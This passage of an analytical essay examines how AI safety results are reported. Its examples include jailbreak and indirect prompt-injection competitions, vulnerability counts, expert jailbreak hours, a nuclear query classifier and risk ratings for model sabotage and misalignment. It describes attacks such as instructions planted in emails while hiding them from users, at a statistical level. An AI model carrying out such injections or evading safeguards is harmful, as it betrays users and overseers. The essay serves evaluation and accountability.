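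After a month the participants had made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. An honest summary could therefore be any of these:

- Participants made the models fail more than 62,000 times.
- About 3.4% of attempts succeeded.
- Participants broke every model.

The count of 62,000 successes is the least informative figure. Part of the prize money depended on the total number of successes, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to use it again. There were at most 968 combinations of the 22 models and 44 target behaviours, which gives an average of about 64 successes for each. The successes are certainly not 62,000 different flaws, but people soon described them that way. Beaumont wrote that the exercise had "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities across sectors". The business magazine Raconteur reported more than 62,000 "harmful behaviours", although the organisers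 had specified 44.

The 3.4% rate has a denominator, but it averages over beginners and experts, and over first guesses and polished attacks. It is also low only for a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. Attempts are not independent, but the competition's best attacks did even better than this. When the researchers ran them against 19 models, a single attempt produced between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them on most models.

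The paper also gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which it defines as successes divided by user sessions. One session could evidently include several attempts. If the 12.7% is a pooled figure, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, averaging three or four attempts each. A reader who saw 3.4% in one article and 12.7% in another might well think that one was wrong, or that the models had changed.

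"Every model broke" is the best of the three summaries for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with medical records. It is a valid bound on robustness, since no model in the competition could withstand determined attackers. But it is useless for measuring progress, because it would also be true of models that were ten times harder to break.

The totals are a poor measure of change over time, as a second competition shows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 newer models on the same platform.

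| | 2025 competition | Later competition |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models broken | 22 | 13 |

The number of failures fell by 86%, but the failure rate barely changed. Neither figure is good evidence about the models, because the task was different. In the later competition, participants could only plant instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email, and in most of the scenarios they also had to keep the user from noticing. Planted instructions had succeeded far more often than direct requests in 2025 (27.1% against 5.7%), so limiting participants to them would raise the rate, while requiring concealment would lower it. The size of these effects is unknown.

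Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes on every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Twice as many attempts would presumably have produced about twice as many successes. The number of successes in such a contest therefore depends as much on the prize money and the closing date as on the models.

Comparisons within a single competition are more trustworthy. In the later one, success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers randomised the model names that participants saw, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. However, participants could choose where to focus their effort, and a few skilled ones disproportionately influenced the results. The models also ran under different settings, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason before answering and most of the others could not. The 17-fold gap is probably still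 real, but these factors could explain a gap as small as that between 2% and 3%.

### Software flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic began to publish a count of the security flaws that its AI models had found in other people's software. The count is an ambiguous measure of safety, because each flaw shows that the model can do something attackers want to do, but the software becomes safer if someone repairs the flaw.

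On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found "thousands" of high-severity vulnerabilities. The company published totals and a few examples because it could not publish most of the details. By convention, people who find a software flaw wait 90 days before describing it publicly, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update.

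*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, made it possible to check how the company got from the model's raw output to its headline figure. The model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. It rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People then checked 1,752 of these, with six outside security firms doing most of the work and Anthropic the rest. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code.

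The arithmetic is right, and publishing the sample size was good practice. If the 1,752 were a random sample, the true figure would almost certainly lie between about 3,750 and 4,000. However, the update does not explain how they were chosen. If the checkers began with the clearest cases, the remaining 4,450 would be less likely to be serious. If they were half as likely, the total would be about 2,500. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated as less severe, and the model may have underrated some of those. The safest claim is that there were at least 1,094 serious flaws, the number that people had confirmed.

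By 2 November, the number of candidates had grown to 37,966, including some from other Claude models, according to a dashboard from Anthropic (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. Anthropic gives priority to flaws of high and critical severity, so the reviewed cases are unlikely to be typical. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 94.2% rate to all 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic does not do so.

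The 6,009 confirmed flaws include some that someone else had already reported and some that the software's maintainers do not intend to repair, for example because users can't normally reach the affected code. Anthropic therefore calls the confirmed total only "one proxy for impact". It has also published a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can check the details it releases later.

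The totals also rise when flaws become easier to detect. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, though the newer version surely did not contain ten times as many flaws.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

These counts leave out the flaws that nobody has found. Two teams that test the same system can estimate how many remain by comparing their lists of flaws. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

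Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in a model, a second team finds 24, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, which is half. If it also found half of all the flaws that exist, then its 30 are half the total, and the total is 60. As a formula:

estimated total = first team's flaws × second team's flaws ÷ flaws found by both

If one team finds 30 flaws, another finds 24, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60. The teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, so an estimated 18 have not been found. The method suits secret results because a developer can publish the two teams' counts and the overlap without describing any flaw.

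The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With these numbers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the number of flaws left could be anywhere from almost none to more than 30. The estimate also assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is about equally easy to find, and testers of AI models will often break these assumptions.

If both teams use the same methods, they will tend to find the same flaws. This increases the overlap, which is the denominator of the formula, so the estimate shrinks. Suppose a model has 100 flaws, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. Each should find 27 flaws, and they should have between 14 and 15 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 50, half the true number. The teams would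 have found about 39 different flaws and would report that roughly 11 remained, when about 61 did.

The worst case is a type of flaw that neither team knows how to look for, because it appears on neither list and has no effect on the estimate. Two teams that had trained together and read the same papers could find almost the same flaws and conclude that they had found nearly all of them. The estimate is more convincing when the teams have different backgrounds, such as biology and professional hacking, but both should test the same areas. If one team tests only biology and the other only hacking, their lists will share few flaws and the estimate will be much too high.

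The developer must also not change the model between the two tests. If it repairs the first team's flaws before the second team starts, the overlap will be close to zero and the formula will give an enormous total. Somebody must also decide when two flaws are the same. Software flaws usually have a location in the code, but two jailbreaks may be different wordings of one idea. The researchers behind the 2025 competition looked for related attacks by measuring text similarity. A similar rule would work for capture-recapture if the developer chose it before comparing the lists. A loose rule would increase the overlap and make the model look safer.

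### When testers find nothing

A count of zero failures is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a failure never occurs in n random trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By this rule, after zero failures in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The rule approximates the highest failure rate at which a run with no failures would still have a 5% chance of happening. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3 ÷ n when n is large. For example, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

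The rule works for accidents in ordinary use. A developer could draw 300 conversations at random from last month's traffic and have people read them. If the readers found no harmful answers, the developer could claim that fewer than 1% of that month's conversations contained one, provided the readers would have recognised it. That may still not be very reassuring for a service with a million conversations a day, because the result is consistent with up to 10,000 harmful ones daily.

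A count of clean random tests is a poor guide to safety when someone is trying to cause the failure. An attacker searches for an input that works rather than picking one at random, and can then reuse it and share it with others. Suppose that only one input in a million gets past a model's safeguards. Random testing would need about three million clean trials to establish a rate that low, but an attacker who had the right input would still succeed close to 100% of the time.

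The rule of three does not fit failed red-team attacks either. Three hundred variations on an idea that does not work are closer to one trial than to 300. In the later competition, some combinations of model and target behaviour had no successful attacks. Combinations averaged around 500 attempts each, so the rule would put the failure rate below about 0.6%. But participants chose what to attack and could drop a target that looked difficult, so some of those zeros may reflect a lack of effort. The attempts also do not represent what a better-funded attacker would try next year.

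A small test could easily have found no flaws in Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that competition. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, 300 attempts drawn at random from those made against it would include no successes about 22% of the time. A developer that reports zero findings should therefore publish the number of attempts and whether they were random draws or a deliberate search. If the search was deliberate, the developer should not give a percentage.

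### Flaws fixed

The number of flaws fixed seems the best of these measures, because fixing them is what finally reduces the risk. It needs to appear next to the number still open, as Anthropic's figures show. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the dashboard's figures as of May, and the last two rows below are calculated from those figures.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
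|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws by November, and the share patched had doubled. Over the same months, the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled. Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven new reports for every new patch. Someone could truthfully cite the rise in patches and in the share patched to claim progress, or the rise in unpatched flaws to raise the alarm.

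Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so some may describe flaws that do not exist and will never need a patch. Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, which makes the patch count too low. The count can also overstate protection, because a patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable proxy than confirmed flaws, but a slow one.

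How quickly flaws are fixed also depends heavily on who has to fix them. Businesses that used another Claude model to check their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers are usually volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A difference in patching speed between the two groups would reflect their staffing more than the quality of the reports.

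Figures for repairs to AI models themselves are much scarcer. Beaumont wrote that AISI had "uncovered and helped fix" critical vulnerabilities, and that its work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of them, but he did not say how many were fixed. "Fixed" is also less precise for a jailbreak than for a software flaw, because a developer can block one version of an attack and leave others working. A repair count would be more informative if the original testers retested each repair and confirmed that it worked.

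US bank supervision has a longer history of publishing totals for confidential findings. When Federal Reserve examiners find a problem at a bank, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the problem is urgent. The bank is not allowed to disclose these findings. The Federal Reserve publishes totals of open findings for groups of banks in its regular *Supervision and Regulation Report*, so the public can see whether the number is rising but not which banks have the problems.

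After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed in its April review that the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Outsiders need the comparison because they don't know how many findings a bank of that size normally has. A count this far above average suggests that the bank was gathering problems faster than it solved them, or that its examiners were unusually strict. Comparing a bank with its peers therefore works only if examiners are about equally strict everywhere.

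Even then, a count gives the same weight to a gap in the paperwork as to a bad plan for surviving a run on deposits. A bank could close 20 minor findings in a year, report excellent progress, and leave open the one that would ruin it. Reporting the number of serious findings and the age of the oldest would help, without revealing what the findings were. Publishing these figures also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. The supervisors knew about the bank's open findings before it failed.

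The Federal Reserve's system would be hard to copy for AI because there are so few companies. The Fed supervises enough banks that a total for a large group reveals almost nothing about any one of them. According to The Decoder, CAISI has access to models from five major developers. If it published a total of 50 open findings, a developer with 12 of them could work out that its four rivals had 38 between them. If the total jumped just after one company released a new model, people would guess whose findings they were.

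## Substitute tests, expert hours and risk levels in place of scores

A count measures what testers did, and readers have to infer from it what the model is like. To get closer to the undisclosed result, publishers can report the score on a safer version of the secret test, the time an expert needed to defeat a safeguard, or an overall level of risk. These look much more like results than a count does, so it is easier to forget that they are proxies.

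### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

A substitute test is informative to the extent that passing it takes the same skills as passing the secret original. Outsiders usually can't check this, because they would need to see the original.

Nuclear weapons are an acute case because the US government classifies much of what a tester needs to recognise a dangerous answer. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. Anthropic later described the work but gave no results from the red-teaming itself.

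Anthropic published figures for a safeguard instead. After a year of testing, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories (here "concerning" and "benign"). Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate and was already running on a limited amount of traffic.

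To protect NNSA's secrets and its customers' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts rather than classified files or real user data. It generated the prompts from examples the agency provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated this process. In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all queries correctly.

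The share of harmful prompts in the test set follows from these figures. If that share is p, then 0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962, so p is about 0.73. A set of 300 would have contained roughly 220 harmful prompts and 80 harmless ones. The claim of zero false positives rests on those roughly 80 harmless prompts, and by the rule of three the true rate on prompts like these could be nearly 4%.

An accuracy of 96% on a test set that is three-quarters harmful doesn't show how often a flag is right in real traffic, where most conversations are harmless. Suppose 10,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 10 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch nine or ten of those. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the others, that would add about 100 flags, and ten of every eleven flags would be mistakes.

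Anthropic took the zero as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, but reported in the same post that it had flagged some when events in the Middle East led people to talk about nuclear weapons. A second step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, cleared them. Anthropic acknowledged that real conversations were messier than its synthetic prompts, which were clear examples. It judged that the classifier still performed well on real conversations, but gave no rates. It also reported that the classifier had caught test prompts from its own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic did not report how many of those prompts the classifier missed.

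The 96% is therefore decent evidence that NNSA's list can be turned into a working filter. It is much weaker evidence about how the filter would handle disguised questions, and no evidence about how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. Its bearing on remaining risk is also limited. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because a shortage of materials holds back nuclear attackers more than a lack of knowledge does.

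NNSA could make the substitute more convincing by writing new prompts using the indicators it kept classified, running the classifier on them in its own secure environment, and publishing only the detection rate and the number of prompts. The rate would reveal no weapons information, but an attacker could infer from a low rate that the filter was worth trying to evade.

### Novices in a laboratory

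In biology, the usual substitute is a written test. Models now beat experts on several of these tests, and non-experts in AISI's study had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virus protocol when a model helped them. But the worry is what a novice could do in a laboratory, and people can fail there even with a good protocol.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the written scores carry over to laboratory work, using a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without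 safety classifiers, so refusals by those filters could not hide the models' abilities. Participants got no protocols and no training beyond safety and the use of AI.

The trial was itself a substitute test. Its participants tried to produce a modified virus that laboratories routinely use to carry genes, on the assumption that this takes similar skills to making a dangerous virus.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

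So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 2.6 times the rate, for the trial's own statistical test to reach the usual 5% level. The trial would probably have missed a true doubling, so it does not prove that AI gave no help.

There are signs that the AI gave some help. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.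 This is the most useful single figure from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give, because the researchers chose to pool the tasks after seeing how few people finished.

The result is still far below what the written test suggested. At completion rates this low, odds and rates are nearly equal, so even the top of the trial's interval is well below 4.7. Differences in the people, tasks and models studied may explain some of the gap. The chat logs suggest another reason, which is that participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users first ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

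UK AISI has reported more positive results from its own laboratory studies. Novices succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is hard to interpret because keen participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern among their AI users in the cell-growing task and found no clear relationship.

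The written tests are still useful. Models that scored badly on questions about laboratory work would be unlikely to help anyone do it, so a low score would be reassuring, though a high score is ambiguous. The trial may also understate what AI could do for a determined person, since its participants had only four hours of training in using the models and clearly struggled to use them well. It tested models from mid-2025, so a developer that relies on it to play down a newer model's score is assuming that the gap between written test scores and laboratory performance has stayed the same size.

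### Hours of expert effort

A natural measure of safeguard strength is how long an expert takes to break through. Testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes this way. The time seems safe to publish because it does not reveal the expert's method, and it indicates how strong the safeguard was, which a report that it was broken does not. AISI's 40-fold figure comes from two such times, 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one.

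The two attacks were about equally effective, with models complying with 98% and 89% of harmful requests, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But UK AISI gives only one time figure per model, with no range and no count of testers. One figure is a poor guide to the average, because a tester might have had the right idea in the first hour or the twentieth.

The institute says it left both models unnamed to show broad trends, not to compare particular developers, so a reader can't tell whether the same company made both. The institute also found that two recent models from different companies needed very different amounts of expert time for the same category of request, one of them only 30 minutes. If the 10-minute model came from a company with weak defences and the 7-hour model from a company with strong ones, much of the 40-fold difference could have existed all along. The comparison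 can't separate progress over time from a difference between companies, although the phrase "released six months apart" suggests progress.

The type of request matters almost as much. On one model on a single date, a universal jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for a non-biological category, a 30-fold difference. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the 40-fold figure comes from near the top of the range. The institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the systems and categories measured. Open-weight models took 20 minutes to jailbreak, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed model.

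The 10 minutes for the older model exclude the time it took to discover the weakness, because the tester used one that was already public. The tester of the newer model had to invent an attack. The ratio of 40 therefore partly reflects whether somebody else had already done the work. Hours measure the effort needed for the first break, and later breaks can take far less. If the new attack became public and the developer did not block it, the next person might need only minutes to break the newer model too.

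The number of hours also depends on the testers' skill and access. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. Experts learn from each model they test, so a team that returns after six months should be faster against the same defences, and its hours will understate any improvement. Anthropic found that government testers discovered flaws sooner when it let them see the scores its classifiers gave to their attempts. An outside attacker would not see those scores. If a company withdrew this access the following year, its expert hours would rise even if the model were no safer.

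A publisher could address most of this in a sentence or two by stating how many people tried, how much experience they had, what inside information they received, and whether a publicly known attack was enough. None of these details would help anyone break a model.

### Attempts that never finish

Some testers give up, so a publisher that averages expert hours over only the successful attempts will get a figure that is too low. The error grows as safeguards improve, because more testers fail.

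Suppose three experts attack a model's safeguard. One breaks it after 5 hours, another after 7, and the third gives up after 10. The two successes average 6 hours, but that figure leaves out the strongest evidence for the safeguard, which is that it withstood the third expert for 10 hours. Counting the third attempt as a success at 10 hours raises the average to 7.3, which is still too low because the expert hadn't succeeded by then.

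Statisticians call the third attempt *censored*. We know that the time to break is more than 10 hours but not how much more. To use that information, we need an assumption about how breaks occur. The simplest is a constant break rate, meaning that an expert who has not yet succeeded is just as likely to do so in the next hour as in any earlier one. Call the rate λ. The chance of still having no break after t hours is then e^(−λt), and the chance density of a break at exactly t is λe^(−λt). Multiplying the terms for all three experts gives the likelihood of what happened:

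λe^(−5λ) × λe^(−7λ) × e^(−10λ) = λ²e^(−22λ)

This is greatest when λ = 2/22, or one break for every 11 hours of work. The hours per break are simple enough to calculate by hand, as the total hours, including the unsuccessful ones, divided by the number of breaks.

| Treatment of the abandoned attempt | Calculation | Average time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | (5 + 7) ÷ 2 | 6 hours |
| Count it as a break at 10 hours | (5 + 7 + 10) ÷ 3 | 7.3 hours |
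| Count its hours but no break | (5 + 7 + 10) ÷ 2 | 11 hours |

Two breaks are too few to estimate the average precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 hours to about 90, so a developer that reported "11 hours" would be claiming far more precision than it had. If nobody breaks the model, the rule of three applies again, and thirty hours without a break would support only the claim that the average is at least 10 hours.

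An average of 11 hours also leaves a real chance of a much earlier break. If the rate of success is constant, an expert has a 9% chance of getting through in the first hour and a 37% chance within five. If 100 equally skilled people attacked at once and worked independently, the first break would come in under 7 minutes on average. That figure is too pessimistic because real attackers copy each other's ideas and are rarely experts, but a popular model has many users who could try.

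The assumption of a constant rate may well be wrong. Testers who are learning how a safeguard works should become more likely to succeed, and those who have run out of ideas should become less likely. A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids this assumption. At each break, it estimates the share of testers who would remain unsuccessful, using only those still trying. In the example, one of three succeeds at 5 hours, leaving two-thirds, and one of the remaining two succeeds at 7, leaving a third. The median time to break is therefore 7 hours. The curve stops at 10 hours because nobody is still trying after that. Hong and colleagues used such curves for their laboratory tasks, where most participants had not finished when the trial ended.

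Both methods assume that people stop for reasons unrelated to how close they are to succeeding. This holds if testers stop only at a fixed time limit, but not if some quit because the attack looks hopeless. In that case, the true time to break is probably longer than either method suggests. Developers that want comparable figures from year to year should set the limit in advance and report how many testers reached it.

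### What "very low" covers

A verdict such as "threshold not reached" discloses almost nothing that an attacker could use, but other readers also learn very little from it unless they know how often the developer's tests would get it wrong. Suppose readers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is over some danger threshold. If the tests would clear 95% of safe models but also half of the dangerous ones, a verdict of "not reached" should lower that estimate to about 12%. If the tests would instead clear only one dangerous model in 20, the same verdict should lower it to about 1%.

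Reporting only whether a model reached a threshold also hides how close it came. In one Anthropic trial, people spent two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The second score was 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. But Anthropic put a margin of 13 percentage points on the 63%, which gives a range of 2.0 to 3.0 for the ratio, even before allowing for chance in the control group's score. "Threshold not reached" would have been true, but it would have left out this uncertainty and the fact that Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed stronger protections.

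Anthropic published the numbers, so readers can see how close the result was. But the February 2026 *Risk Report* lists the 2.53 in the column for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, and readers need to read the accompanying note to learn that the company had not repeated the trial on that model.

"Cannot rule out" describes the developer's evidence more than the model. A developer might use the phrase because a model did alarmingly well on a hard test, or because the test is now so easy that every new model passes it. The second reason is becoming common, which will make the phrase less informative.

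Verbal risk levels have no fixed boundaries. The *Risk Report* described the risk of sabotage by the company's own models as "very low but not negligible" and that of new kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its summary table gives no probability for either. Since late 2025, Anthropic has used similar words about a series of quite different models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, covered the models the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an earlier verdict on another model, Claude Fable 5. Three weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its risk estimate because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

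| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Harmful autonomous actions by models deployed that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage, chiefly by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| July 2026 | Alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes situations, across the company | Low |

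The risk could have doubled or stayed flat between October and July without changing the wording. The higher level in August indicates that Anthropic believes the risk rose, but not by how much. The rows also cover different subjects, so treating the column as a single series assumes they are comparable.

Some risk verdicts rely on comparing a new model with one already assessed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview in capability and that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations". This approach saves a lot of testing and is sensible when the earlier verdict is sound, but if that verdict was wrong, every later one that relies on it will be wrong too.

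The wording of a risk level can vary even within one document. In the automated research section of its February report, Anthropic called the same risk "low" in two places and "very low" in two others. It rated that risk as low in its August report, according to a summary carried by Webull. A reader would see an increase when comparing only the headline tables but might see no change when comparing the text.

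A rating of remaining risk also assumes that the safeguards were running. In February Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed real-time conversation filters among its protections. In August it disclosed that those filters had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate a model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. The 133 million figure counts exchanges, not misuse, and none of them may have led to harm. But one of the protections behind February's rating had a large gap for at least part of the period it covered, and readers could not have suspected this from the words "very low".

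Numerical bands are a better way to withhold exact figures. American companies that receive secret national-security requests for customers' data cannot publish exact totals, but the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets them report ranges. A company that separates the requests by type must use wide bands, such as 0 to 499 for each half-year. If it combines all types over a full year, it may use bands of 100. The lowest band always starts at zero, so readers cannot distinguish a company that received no requests from one that received a few dozen.

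With these bands, a company that reports 0 to 499 requests twice in a row might have gone from none to 499, and one that moves up a band might have received only one more request. But the edges are public and the same for every company, so readers can calculate the smallest possible change. A move from the 500–999 band to the 1,500–1,999 band, for example, means at least 501 more requests. Readers can't calculate this for a move from "very low" to "low". An AI developer could use bands in the same way to report, for instance, the share of attacks that succeed (under 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 20% and over 20%), as long as it fixed the edges before running the test.

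### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February verdict on automated research drew on a survey that shows how much evidence a risk level can leave out. The risk is that AI could take over scientific research and speed it up so much that it upsets the balance of power between nations, or gives a badly behaved AI system dangerous technology. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every field, and rated the risk as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not do AI research unaided.

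Anthropic's ordinary tests could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of research problems. On a second set it scored 0.613, just over the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic would have ruled this out. The test's designer had set that threshold by judgement. The verdict therefore depended mainly on asking people who used the model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that the company went ahead based on a staff survey, although he thought other companies' systems were worse.

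Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and surrounding software could, within three months, turn Claude Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The *Risk Report* summarised the answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which the company supplied the survey questions and other unpublished material, explains the basis for that sentence. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Even a unanimous result would have shown only that everyone thought the chance was below 50%, not that it was very low.

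Five of the 16 employees initially chose some other answer. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's system card but left it out of the *Risk Report*. The company contacted the five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the reply with the rest. METR considered the summary inaccurate and proposed that Anthropic report that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one had not directly answered.

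The follow-up was reasonable, since people do misread survey questions. But Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk and did not check whether any of the other 11 had misunderstood in the opposite direction, so corrections could only push the result towards "safe". METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, though it noted that people may feel more pressure in a direct message than in a form.

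The survey's framing leaned the same way. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, employees read in its first line that their answers would help to rule that level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". The survey also described the improvements in tools and software as "modest", but the *Risk Report* left that word out, which makes the employees appear to have ruled out more than they did.

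Sixteen is a small number in any case. Even if they had been a random sample and had all clearly said no when first asked, up to 17% of the company's technical staff could still have disagreed. METR also doubted that employees can judge such questions well, because software developers in its own trials had misjudged how much AI affected their work.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the *Risk Report*, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the *Risk Report* alone.

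The summary still had its original wording when METR sent Anthropic its review on 27 April. In May METR (2026) published that review alongside a second one, written on the assumption that Anthropic would restore "modest" and make the unanswered question clear. METR advised readers to use the first. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. If respondents had chosen their own percentages, Anthropic could have published all 16 numbers without revealing anything about how the model works.

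## How selective disclosure and changed definitions mislead

A developer can mislead readers with accurate figures by choosing which ones to release or by changing what it counts. Readers' main defence against selective disclosure is to assume that withheld figures are unfavourable, and economists have identified when this defence works.

### Silence as bad news

Suppose ten developers have run the same safeguard test, everyone knows this, and anyone can verify a published score. The developer with the best score publishes it. Readers can then infer that the other nine did worse, so the second-best developer publishes too, to separate itself from the other eight. This continues until only the worst is silent, and readers can infer its rank. Economists call this *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence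 is Safest* (2018) summarises it in plain language.

The argument works only if readers can verify results and know that every developer has one, and if publishing has no drawbacks of its own. Secret safety tests often meet none of these conditions. Another obstacle, and the subject of the article, is that a firm may not know what its audience wants to hear. A high score on a hacking test might alarm a regulator but please customers who want to find flaws in their own software, so it isn't obvious which developer should publish first.

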